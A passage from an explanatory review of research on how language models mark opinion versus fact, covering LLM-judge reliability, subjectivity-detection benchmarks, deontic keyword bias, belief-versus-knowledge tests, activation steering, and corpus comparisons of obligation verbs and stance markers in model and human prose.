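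- The prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) asks whether a response is "hedged" and defines hedging as opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats. A reply that flatly condemns reading the messages but mentions one exception would count as hedged.
- *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) has a model extract expressions of uncertainty, and its examples include "I think". "I think that was cruel" would therefore count as uncertain even if the writer had no doubt at all.
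- In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a group of models scores how confident a sentence sounds from 0 to 100, using only its wording and ignoring anything they know about the subject. The sentences about Paris and about private messages should both get high scores.

These measures suit research on whether models express the right amount of doubt about facts, which is the purpose of the last two. None of the three prompts includes a question for the judge about what kind of claim a sentence makes. A researcher could easily add one, but would then have to check whether the judge answered it accurately.

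On the TED talks, three mid-sized open models agreed with the expert about as well as the students did. Their alphas for whether a sentence was evaluative were between 0.30 and 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the students. The strongest current models may do better. But the expert was one person, and disagreeing with her on sentences like "We have knowledge" isn't obviously a mistake.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used GPT-4.1-mini to sort free-form replies into verdicts and compared its labels with those of two people on 59 replies. The model agreed less with the two people (kappas of 0.356 and 0.465) than they did with each other (0.588). It put 40% of replies in the "no verdict" category, compared with 15% to 19% for the people. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the model mistook hedged advice for a refusal to judge. If so, their estimate that 21.0% of the free-form replies gave no verdict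 is probably too high. A model that makes this mistake would also be a poor choice for measuring opinion marking, because it would miss gently worded judgments.

Judges can also react to the markers themselves. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash review 504 papers in versions that differed in how confident they sounded. Adding hedges to a confident version lowered the scores from all three models, though the edits were meant to change only the style. A judge identifying value judgments might likewise treat hedged sentences as opinions and unhedged ones as facts, which would invalidate the measurement. Researchers could test for this by giving the judge the same claim with and without a hedge and checking whether its label changes.

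Judges are much more reliable when the question is concrete. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide which of two candidates, if either, a response favoured. On 720 responses, its kappa with a human rater was 0.978. Some developers report only raw agreement, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often each label occurred. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which announces a test of how chatbots handle news, gives 86% agreement between its judges and a consensus of experts. If the judges and the experts each passed three quarters of the responses, for example, chance agreement would be 62.5% and kappa about 0.63.

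Researchers can also train a classifier to separate subjective from objective sentences, or have raters score replies on a scale made for one type of reply, such as the permission scale for advice in *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026).

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would label sentences that models wrote by the kind of claim each one makes, how its wording marks that kind, and how disputed the claim is. No published benchmark seems to do all of this, though some do part of it.

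Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, come closest to measuring what kind of claim a model makes. They took 1,913 claims from older models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Annotators marked a claim as "unevaluable" if evidence could not settle it even in principle. One subtype was "value or normative statement", such as "The government should be more transparent." Unevaluable claims made up 9.1% of the total, but that includes three other subtypes, such as a model's statements about its own abilities. The share is probably also an underestimate, because a claim kept the label only if all three annotators chose it. More importantly, before annotation, a model split the answers into short standalone claims and revised them to make them easier to verify. This revision can remove phrases like "in my view".

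Bhargava and colleagues test whether models treat questions of fact and questions of value differently. They gave six models 697 pairs of equally qualified candidates with different demographics, and asked both who was likely to be chosen and who should be. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the candidates equally 55 percentage points more often when asked who should be chosen than when asked who was likely to be. For GPT-5.5, the difference was −14 points. The judge ignored tone and disclaimers, so these results measure the models' choices, not their wording. A model could distinguish between the two questions and still state an opinion as fact, for example by writing "she is the right choice."

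When a sentence mixes fact and opinion, a test of opinion marking should let raters label each part separately. *AFaCTA* (2024), a project on finding claims to fact-check, also counts an opinion as a factual claim if it explicitly presents verifiable facts. This rule makes sense for fact-checkers, who don't want to miss anything they could check. But under it, "About a third of partnered adults have this sneaky habit" is labeled only as a factual claim, so the data doesn't distinguish the statistic from the insult in "sneaky".

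The test could collect free-form replies from current models and from people to ordinary questions about relationships, news and politics. One group of raters would label the kind of claim each sentence makes. They should see the sentence without its hedges and self-mention, so that "I think" doesn't sway them, but with its attributions, which do affect the kind of claim. A second group would see the original wording and label markers of certainty and opinion separately. "It is probably wrong" would then count as marked for doubt, and "in my view it is wrong" as marked for opinion.

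Researchers have to use sources outside the reply to judge how disputed a claim is. For value judgments, a public survey would be enough, such as the Pew Research Center question about looking through a partner's phone. For factual claims, a public survey would mostly measure what people know, so the test should use the state of the evidence or of expert opinion.

A simple score could then compare the two kinds of claim:

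> marking gap = share of value judgments marked as opinion − share of factual claims marked as opinion

Subtracting the percentage of factual claims a model marks as opinion from the percentage of value judgments it marks prevents the model from scoring well by putting "in my view" in front of everything. A model that marks 80% of its value judgments and 75% of its factual claims has a gap of only 5 percentage points, and its readers learn almost nothing from the label. A model that marks 60% of its value judgments and 5% of its factual claims has a gap of 55 points. Researchers should calculate the gap separately for disputed claims, since few readers need an opinion label on a widely shared judgment such as "torture is wrong".

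Such a test would be affordable. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, who together spent nine minutes on each. The replies averaged 11.3 claims, so 500 replies would cost about $42,000 at that price. Labels for kind and marking should cost less because raters don't need to read web pages, although the opinion survey would add to the cost. Agreement between raters is a harder problem than cost. If they can't agree on whether "checking a partner's phone is unhealthy" is a medical or a moral claim, a majority vote would hide the disagreement. Publishing the split would be better, since ordinary readers will probably be divided too.

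## Can models tell opinions from facts in what they read?

Language models summarise news, check claims and rate other models' replies. They do these tasks better if they can recognise value judgments in text they didn't write. This is a separate skill from marking their own opinions, because a model could sort opinions from facts perfectly and still write "that was cruel" as if it were a fact.

Researchers have tested parts of this skill by asking models to sort news sentences, spot obligations and distinguish a person's beliefs from the truth. Some have also looked for related distinctions inside the models. Several of the failures they report are much smaller when the question makes clear what the researchers mean.

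### Sorting sentences from the news

CheckThat! is a yearly competition for fact-checking software. Since 2023, one of its tasks has been to label sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. The 2025 round used about 14,000 sentences in nine languages (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity*). The English test set has 300 sentences from articles on controversial topics. Human annotators labelled 215 of them objective and 85 subjective.

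The competition scores each label with a measure called F1:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the label "subjective", precision is the share of sentences a program labels subjective that the annotators also labeled subjective. Recall is the share of the annotators' subjective sentences that the program correctly identifies. The final score, macro F1, is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A program that labeled every English sentence objective would be right 72% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.42.

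The best English system scored 0.81. It was a smaller model that its team had trained for the task and supplemented with word statistics. A group of models that included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, all since replaced, came third with 0.77. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025), in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, built that system, and on earlier English data they tried several ways of instructing GPT-4o-mini:

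| Instructions to GPT-4o-mini | Precision (subjective) | Recall (subjective) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "OBJ" or "SUBJ" | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| The same, with the annotation rules | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Rules and six labelled examples | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Two models argue for opposite labels and a third decides | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

With the shortest instructions, the annotators disagreed with two thirds of the model's "subjective" labels. Adding rules and examples to the instructions raised the score by 0.22 without any change to the model, so much of the poor first result probably came from not telling the model what the competition counts as subjective.

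The competition's definition is not the everyday one. Ruggeri, Antici and colleagues (2023), in *On the Definition of Prescriptive Annotation Guidelines for Language-Agnostic Subjectivity Detection*, designed the rules for fact-checking. A fact-checker can verify an objective sentence directly, but has to rewrite a subjective one first to extract a claim. Six annotators tried out a draft of the rules and had trouble with four kinds of sentence, so the guidelines settle each of them:

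| Borderline case | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | "He looked like he was on the verge of crying." | Objective |
| Quotation | "Crosbie is an extremely violent man who has no place in society" (quoted in an article) | Objective |
| Intensifier | US rockets "have so damaged Moscow's logistics" | Subjective |
| Speculation | "Putin will hope to sow uncertainty" | Subjective |

The rule for quotations fits the distinction between making a judgment and reporting one, since an article that quotes a harsh opinion only reports it. The other rules fit less well, because both examples that count as subjective are factual claims, one about the effect of rockets and one about what a president will hope to do. The guidelines themselves state that "so damaged" may just mean "damaged in this way".

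The rule on speculation confuses how sure a claim is with what kind of claim it is. Elbouanani and colleagues' version tells the model that factual information is objective even if it is debatable, but that statements implying uncertainty are subjective. Under those instructions, "Your partner is texting a colleague" should be objective and "Your partner is probably texting a colleague" subjective, although both make the same kind of claim. "Reading someone's private messages without asking is wrong" would also be subjective, so a program could label all three sentences correctly without distinguishing a guess from a moral judgment.

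The labels are also inconsistent. Annotators' agreement on the English test set was only 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. In the Ukrainian data, which one person labelled, two sample sentences both report somebody else's opinion, but their labels are hard to reconcile. A sentence saying that a vice-chancellor believes European regulation is not up to its task is labelled "subjective", while one in which Donald Trump says that Europe has a big problem with immigration is labelled "objective".

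Elbouanani and colleagues found worse problems in the Arabic data, where none of their prompts scored above 0.55 in early tests. The annotators had labelled an invitation to watch a live broadcast of the World Cup opening as subjective, and a call for "other fronts" to unite against "the enemy" as objective. When a native speaker on the team relabelled a small sample, the score rose to 0.65. A similar method had reached 0.84 on the 2023 Arabic data.

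One alternative to labelling each text as opinion or fact is to score it on a scale. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), people and GPT-5 score texts from 0 (very objective) to 100 (very subjective), which suits texts that mix the two. But a guess and a mild moral criticism could both score 50, so the score can't show what kind of claim a text makes.

### Does "must" make an obligation?

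Normative statements often contain words such as "must" and "should", and a model might rely too heavily on those words. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested this with about 440 everyday sentences, such as "I play with the boy's cars." They made versions with "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to", and asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", meaning that it concerns what is required or allowed. GPT-4o called 2% of the sentences deontic without such a word and 98% with one. The share was also 98% for negated forms such as "must not". For Llama-3.1-70B, adding such a word raised the share from 1% to 86%.

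Park and colleagues define a "keyword effect" by comparing a model's answers to the two versions:

> *f*(answer with the word) > *f*(answer without the word)

Here *f* scores an answer, either as 1 for "deontic" and 0 for "not deontic", or as a number between 0 and 1. The effect exists if the inequality holds consistently across sentences. Park and colleagues don't regard the effect as an error in itself, because people react to "must" too. They call it a *bias* if the word raises the score even when the situation described involves no obligation.

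This definition looks for an obligation in the original sentence, before "must" was added, even though adding it changes the meaning. "I play with the boy's cars" describes what someone does, while "I must play with the boy's cars" most naturally means that something requires it, perhaps a promise or a babysitting job. The second sentence is about a requirement even if it is untrue or silly, just as a false factual claim is still a factual claim. A linguist would probably call it deontic, so a good part of the 98% may be correct answers to the question asked.

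Other results in the paper support this reading, at least for GPT-4o. When asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without "must". Park and colleagues also wrote 110 scenarios in which someone can't easily keep an obligation, such as a food bank volunteer with a sudden family emergency. Adding "must" had little effect on whether models judged that the person still had to comply, and a much larger effect on how they classified sentences.

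Some of the models' answers are still wrong. Park and colleagues give the example "I must happily attend the pride parade", which expresses enthusiasm, so a model that interprets it as a duty has misread it. Some of the other models also kept responding to "must" under the stricter question. How much of GPT-4o's 98% is wrong depends on how many of the sentences resemble the parade example rather than the babysitter's.

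The comparison with people doesn't settle this either. One hundred participants rated how strongly sentences implied an obligation. For everyday sentences, their average rose from 1.90 to 3.33 out of 5 when "must" was added, while GPT-4o's score rose from 0.10 to 4.90. That looks like a huge difference, but there are several problems with it:

- The participants' scale started at 1, so GPT-4o's 0.10 would have been impossible on it.
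- All four of GPT-4o's scores in the comparison are exactly five times its shares of "deontic" answers (for example, 98% becomes 4.90). They therefore seem to be yes-or-no answers on a stretched scale, and a yes-or-no answer can't express "somewhat".
- The participants answered a different question, whether "the context of the sentence" implied an obligation, which invites them to look past the word "must".

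An average of 3.33 is compatible with most people answering "yes" if they had to choose. A fair comparison would give people and models the same question and scale.

Park and colleagues address the problem by showing the model labelled examples and asking it to reason before answering. In their examples, "Employees must follow safety protocols in the laboratory" is labelled as an obligation, but "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party" and "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!" are not. With two examples of each kind, the share of everyday sentences that GPT-4o called deontic (expressing an obligation) fell from 62% to 6%. With reasoning added, it was 8%. The starting share was 98% in the main experiment, so the answers evidently depend on details of the set-up. Across six models, the average fell from 88% to 41% with examples alone and to 28% with both examples and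 reasoning. Reasoning helped some smaller models a lot. Gemma-9B's share, for example, fell from 36% to 12%.

The examples work partly by teaching the model a narrower meaning of "deontic". By ordinary standards, "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party" is a normative statement, though etiquette is a weak obligation. A model that learned to ignore such statements would do better on this test but would be worse at finding unmarked opinions.

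Even a perfect score would not show that a model can separate opinions from facts. One of the study's sentences, "I must politely take the customer's orders", may report what a waitress's job requires, whereas "You must leave him" expresses the writer's own view. The test doesn't distinguish them because both are deontic.

### Beliefs that happen to be false

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, short for "Knowledge and Belief Evaluation", to test whether models distinguish between fact, belief and knowledge. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. In KaBLE's best-known task, a user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

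James Zou, who led the research with Mirac Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes humans use. The model explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10%".

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the main figures. "Newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

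| | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in checking false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Drop when "I believe that..." introduces a false claim | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Drop when "Mary believes that..." introduces a false claim | 1.6% | 15.5% |

KaBLE doesn't test whether models can tell fact from opinion, though the news service Scimex ran the story as *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*. The claim about the brain is factual, and it is false. Putting "I believe" in front of it adds another factual claim, about what the speaker believes, and neither claim is a value judgment. The headline uses "opinion" for any belief that might be wrong, which again confuses how certain a claim is with what kind of claim it is. A test of fact and opinion would need some beliefs such as "I believe that reading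 a partner's messages is wrong", which a model can't refute by looking anything up.

Scimex's summary also wrongly reports that the models failed to correct false beliefs. According to the press release printed below it, the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

KaBLE does offer evidence on a related skill, keeping track of whose view a sentence reports. The newer models had almost no trouble with Mary's false beliefs, so they evidently can separate what someone believes from what is true. Their errors when the believer is the user must have another cause.

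A convincing explanation, from Nguyen and Salim's *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), is that the models answer a different question from the one asked. Nguyen and Salim gave KaBLE's 1,000 true and false statements to ten open models, including several from the Qwen 3.5 family, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", the models were right 14 points more often when the claim was false.

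We would expect this reversal if the models were checking whether the claim was true. When the user rightly doubted a false claim, the models readily confirmed that the user doubted it. When the claim was true, they were more likely to deny that the user doubted it, even though the user had just said so.

The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In a sample of responses, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true 43% of the time. When the claim was false, they answered correctly in 25% of the responses where they did this and 76% of the others. This alone doesn't prove that fact-checking caused the errors, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", telling the models not to fact-check raised average accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, and telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37%.

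People also rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it, so a reader might well take "Do I believe that?" as a request for reassurance about the facts. In a real conversation, a user who thinks humans use 10% of their brains would usually benefit from the correction. The failure matters more if the user wants a record of what they think, for example when a model takes notes for a therapist. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, so it is unclear how often the leading systems of late 2026 still make this mistake.

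More recent models have also done fairly well on a test of what it means to assert something. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families, on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Both halves could be true, but asserting them together is absurd, because asserting something presents it as what the speaker believes. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed this out in 1942. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

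The models also took account of what the speaker was doing. In one version, a pupil called Robin has to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, and says "but I don't believe that". This makes sense because Robin isn't vouching for the worksheet. The change of setting raised the models' acceptance by 40 points on average, or 53 when they reasoned first. It changed their acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 15 and 6 points, respectively.

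That is encouraging for how models read quotations, where a writer repeats words without endorsing them. But the models may be relying on what they have read about Moore, whom Haiku and the Qwen models named in more than 89% of their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also asked models what a speaker in various situations could say, and separately what situation a speaker must be in to say something, and the answers didn't match well. The test sentences were about things like gates. Nobody seems to have tried a moral sentence such as "Reading the messages is wrong, but I don't believe that", which an expressivist and a realist would explain differently.

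### One direction for "good" and "true"

The results of behavioural tests depend heavily on how the question is worded, which is a reason to look inside the model instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If true statements tend to lie on one side of that space and false ones on the other, a "truth direction" runs between them.

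Researchers look for such directions by *probing*, which usually means training a simple classifier to predict some property of a text from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers use *steering*, which means pushing the activations along that direction while the model is running. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes earlier work in which Marks and Tegmark found a roughly linear truth direction by probing, and Li and colleagues made models more truthful by steering along one.

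Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that a single direction in a model's activations represents both "what is good" and "what is true". They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most. In the layer they studied most closely, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and positions along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answers.

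To steer, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations:

> *h* ← *h* + *aV*

Here *h* is the activations in one layer, *V* is the direction, and *a* sets how hard to push and which way. Pushing towards "support" also made the model rate unrelated news headlines as more positive. Lu and colleagues then had the model judge statements about alphabetical order, such as "a" comes before "b", and found the main direction for that task. The alphabet statements ranked almost identically along the two directions, with a correlation of 0.995.

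Steering also changed the model's reasoning. Strong enough steering towards "right" produced the answer that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, with the explanation that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, steering towards "no" produced an answer about how they differ, and steering towards "yes" produced one about how they are related. Lu and colleagues found similar effects in all eight open models they tested, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

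This is good evidence that a common direction influences many kinds of verdict, but weaker evidence that the models merge goodness and truth. The tasks that Lu and colleagues used to define and compare the directions all required a choice between two sides, such as support or oppose, right or wrong, and positive or negative. A direction that represented something like general agreement would explain most of the results. Lu and colleagues partly agree, since they describe it as a signal for whether the model endorses a proposition, and predict that it would have little effect on a question like "3 + 8 = ?"

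The correlation of 0.995 is also less impressive than it looks. The alphabet statements fall into two groups, true and false, and any two directions that separate the groups cleanly will rank the statements similarly, even if they point to quite different parts of the space.

The direction probably carries some sense of good and bad, not just a general "yes". Lu and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of words in a meaningless context. Steering affected its choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana". A general "yes" could explain the effect on some of these pairs, because they are about agreement. But the direction also lined up closely with how positive the model judged individual words, including "gain" and "loss".

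Even if Lu and colleagues are right, models may still distinguish value judgments from factual claims. The shared direction could represent whether the model accepts a claim, while information about the kind of claim is elsewhere in the activations. To find that information, researchers could train a probe to separate value judgments from factual claims, using sentences of both kinds that the model accepts and rejects. They would then have to test the probe on sentences without giveaway words such as "wrong", because it might only have learned to detect vocabulary. A good test sentence would be the ambiguous "Checking a partner's phone is unhealthy", placed in contexts that make clear which meaning is intended.

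Research on beliefs shows how a model could use shared machinery for what someone believes and what is true, and still keep the two apart. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) studies open models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families with short stories in which, for example, Anna thinks a cup is blue but it is actually red. The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". For the last of these, it gives the real colour by default. According to the paper, belief and reality share one slot for the colour (the "value"), and the model keeps them apart by how it routes information. Moral judgments and factual claims might work in a similar way, but a study of beliefs about things like a cup's colour can't show that they do.

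## How does model prose mark obligation and opinion compared with human prose?

Researchers have compared the wording of models and people in essays, stories, book reviews and answers to questions. The largest comparison, *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026), counted seven expressions of obligation: "must", "ought to", "need to", "has to", "have to", "had to" and "should". Verbs like these often signal advice, so a writer who avoids them may be giving less advice or wording it in a way that is harder to recognise.

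### How large the gap is

Hart and colleagues started with two large existing collections. One pairs narratives from the New York Times with versions by GPT-4o, and the other pairs human and ChatGPT answers to questions about medicine, law, finance and other subjects. They then built two smaller samples in which a person and a model responded to the same prompt. For fiction, they took 150 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a story someone had posted, and asked GPT-4o for a story of about 400 words. For essays, they took 150 written by American 8th and 10th graders and told GPT-4o to write as a student on the same assignments, whose topics included library censorship and the effects of computers. They later gave the fiction prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well.

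| Obligation verbs per 10,000 words | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative non-fiction (GPT-4o) | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| Answers to questions (ChatGPT) | 21.8 | 29.2 |
| Fiction (GPT-4o) | 7.6 | 25.7 |
| Fiction (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 9.7 | 25.7 |
| School essays (GPT-4o) | 25.3 | 52.9 |

Using the same prompt matters because the subject affects how often these verbs appear. A story about a trial will probably contain more of them than one about a picnic. In the fiction sample, the rates work out to roughly 170 obligation verbs in the 150 human stories, 50 in GPT-4o's and 60 in Claude's. Since Claude's rate is close to GPT-4o's, the gap isn't limited to one company's models.

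The difference is only an average. People had the higher rate in just 55% of the fiction pairs and 57% of the essay pairs. Many of the other pairs were ties, often because neither text contained any of these verbs. Most of the difference comes from a minority of human texts that use them heavily. On a separate benchmark of 1,925 documents, people again used more of these verbs (23.6 against 14.1), but the rate was almost useless for telling whether a model had written a particular document.

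Models also use many other words more or less often than people do, so Hart and colleagues checked whether the obligation verbs stand out. They compared GPT-4o's usage with people's for the 300 most common words in their samples. GPT-4o underused the typical obligation verb more than it did about 96% of those words.

The school essays show the largest gap, but they are a poor guide to adult writing. Pupils wrote them in a timed test, and teenagers arguing about library censorship may use "should" more than an experienced essayist would.

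Hart and colleagues also analysed replies that another team had collected from eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Some replies answered requests for personal advice, and others judged posts from r/AmItheAsshole. People used 47.9 obligation verbs per 10,000 words when giving advice and 51.0 when judging posts. Every model used fewer in both cases, with rates between 11.9 and 33.5.

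The length of the replies complicates that result, which looks like the most impressive in the paper. The models' replies averaged about 345 words and the human ones about 124. At the average rates, both contain about 0.6 obligation verbs per reply. A person and a model may both write "You should talk to her," but the model may then add two paragraphs on how to start the conversation. The paper's statistical model adjusts for length only by assuming that obligation verbs should increase in proportion to it. In the fiction and essay samples, people and models wrote about the same amount, so length can't explain the gap there.

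### Mostly "have to"

The total hides large differences between the verbs. These are the averages for the two large collections, leaving out the rare "ought to":

| Per 10,000 words | People | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 | −3.6 |
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 | −1.5 |
| had to | 1.4 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| has to | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 | +0.9 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 | +0.9 |

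"Have to", "has to" and "had to" make up about four fifths of the models' shortfall, and they are the least informative of these verbs about opinions. "I had to take the bus" and "she has to be at work by nine" report constraints, and both could be checked against evidence. "Should" more often expresses a recommendation, and the models used it only about a quarter less than people did. So these two kinds of text provide only modest evidence that models recommend things less often or less openly.

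Hart and colleagues focus more on tone. A parent tells a child "you have to", while an official notice reads "patrons must". The researchers illustrate the difference with two stories about a mother who fears her daughter is turning into a Disney princess. In the human version, a character cries, "I have to! I have to, for my own safety!" In GPT-4o's version, the equivalent line is "Dearest, we really need to talk about these proposals."

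Contractions show the difference in tone even more clearly. People used "can't" 4.9 times per 10,000 words and the models 0.9 times, but the models used "cannot" slightly more than people did. "Shouldn't" and "should not" follow the same pattern. People used the two forms combined 0.8 times per 10,000 words and the models 0.5 times, a gap over 40% smaller than the one for "shouldn't" alone.

The princess story also reveals a problem with the method. Hart and colleagues list "must be a witch" among the phrases that express the mother's predicament, but this "must" expresses a conclusion from evidence, not an obligation. They counted every occurrence of a listed form, and they acknowledge that the same form can have different meanings. "Should" can also express a prediction, as in "the parcel should arrive tomorrow".

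This probably doesn't change the main result, since people used the verbs other than "must" about 19 times per 10,000 words and the models about 12 times. The finding that models use "must" slightly more than people is less certain. Depending on how many of these uses express guesses, the difference in uses that express obligation could be larger, smaller or reversed.

The count misses advice that contains none of the seven expressions, including imperatives and phrases like "it is important to" and "consider talking to her". There is some evidence that models use impersonal phrases like "it is important to" more than people do. *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) compared essays by GPT-4 and by British students, and found that GPT-4 used "essential" 39 times and the students 5 times, although GPT-4's essays had slightly fewer words in total. "It is essential to ban fox hunting" is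 as strong a demand as "we must ban fox hunting", but it sounds more like a finding.

### Formal prose or polite training?

Hart and colleagues think that models learned these habits from formal writing. Developers train models mainly on web pages, books and reference works, which contain relatively little everyday writing like "you have to see this". If that is the cause, models should readily use "must" and "cannot", which are common in regulations and manuals, and "need to", which is common in instructions. They should underuse "have to" and "can't". The two large collections fit this pattern. *Evaluating chatbot authenticity*, which compared output from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a large collection of British English, also supports this explanation. Although the models were acting as chatbots, their output was closer to written genres than to speech and had relatively few stance markers.

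The explanation fits the smaller samples less well. In fiction, both GPT-4o and Claude underused "must" and "need to" as well as the informal verbs. In the school essays, GPT-4o used "need to" only 0.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 7.7 for the pupils, even though ChatGPT had used it more than people did when answering questions. Hart and colleagues suggest that models use "need to" when a task calls for instructions and prefer other verbs when it calls for persuasion. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it would need to be tested on new genres.

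They also ran a historical test, using Google Books data on how often each expression appeared in print. If models follow published prose, they should be closest to people on expressions that have become more common in books. For nine negative forms, the correlation between the change from 1960 to 2019 and the gap between models and people was 0.26, in the predicted direction. For the seven positive forms it was −0.31, in the opposite direction. "Need to" fits the prediction well, since its use in books rose by 620%. But "have to", "has to" and "had to" have also become more common in recent decades, and models underuse all three. The test is weak evidence either way, because with so few expressions, chance could easily produce either correlation.

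A comparison with books from different years fits the explanation less well. Hart and colleagues looked for the year in which American books came closest to each rate. The closest year was 1979 for both GPT-4o's fiction (7.6) and its non-fiction (9.9). That would happen if 1979 had the lowest rate in the series, which starts in 1920. If so, GPT-4o's stories contain fewer obligation verbs than the books of any year in that period, and a habit of writing like a book can't fully explain the low rate.

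Another possible cause is the later stage of training, in which developers reward models for being polite and moderate. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper exposed ChatGPT to real human disputes. It gradually became ruder when the rudeness continued, but often avoided outright insults. They attribute this restraint to that kind of training. A model trained not to offend people might also avoid telling them what they "have to" do.

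Hart and colleagues accept that the training text and later training probably both contribute. They treat the similar results from separately developed models as support for their explanation, the training text, because the models' training texts overlap. But developers also reward similar manners, so the results fit either explanation. A better test would compare the same model before and after later training. If it avoided "have to" even before that training, the training text would be the more likely cause.

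### Evaluation without "I"

To study opinions beyond statements of obligation, researchers have mostly used Hyland's four types of stance marker: hedges, boosters, attitude markers and self-mention. Hart and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Yao and Liu compared academic book reviews by ChatGPT and by people. ChatGPT used more attitude markers than the human reviewers but significantly fewer hedges and self-mentions, so its reviews contained plenty of evaluation but fewer signs of a reviewer making the judgments.

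Jiang and Hyland used the same categories on 145 essays by GPT-4 and 145 by British students, on subjects such as boxing, fox hunting and the lottery:

| Per 1,000 words | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 7.46 | 21.25 |
| Boosters | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| Attitude markers | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| Self-mention | 0.08 | 3.20 |

In nearly 73,000 words, GPT-4 wrote "I" once. The students wrote it 243 times in 78,000.

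The two studies had different results for attitude markers, which ChatGPT overused in reviews and GPT-4 underused in essays. *Rhetorical distinctions* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025), an earlier comparison of essays, also found that ChatGPT underused them. Genre may explain the difference, since a book review has to evaluate the book and academic reviewers have stock adjectives for doing so, such as "valuable" and "timely". In both genres, however, the models used little self-mention, the type of marker that most directly shows whose opinion a sentence expresses.

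Part of the difference in the essays probably comes from the assignment. Jiang and Hyland told GPT-4 that it was an expert in academic writing and asked for a batch of persuasive essays on each topic. The students may also have overused stance markers. They used far more than research articles do, which Jiang and Hyland suggest could reflect inexperience. But GPT-4 used far fewer than research articles do, so its assigned role as an expert can't fully explain the difference.

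The result also depends on which words are counted as hedges. "Would" accounts for 599 of the students' 1,659 hedges, but only 18 of GPT-4's 543. One student argued that many people would lose their jobs if boxing were banned. Here "would" describes the result of a hypothetical ban, and the student may not have doubted that result. Without "would", the rates are 13.6 for the students and 7.2 for GPT-4, so the students hedged about twice as often as GPT-4, rather than almost three times as often.

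A similar correction widens the gap in boosters. Jiang and Hyland count "must" as a booster, and it makes up 37% of GPT-4's total. Without it, the rates are 1.9 for GPT-4 and 8.8 for the students. "Must" was about equally common in both sets of essays, as Hart and colleagues' results would suggest. But Hart and colleagues count it as a marker of obligation, while Jiang and Hyland count it as a marker of certainty, and in many sentences it could be either.

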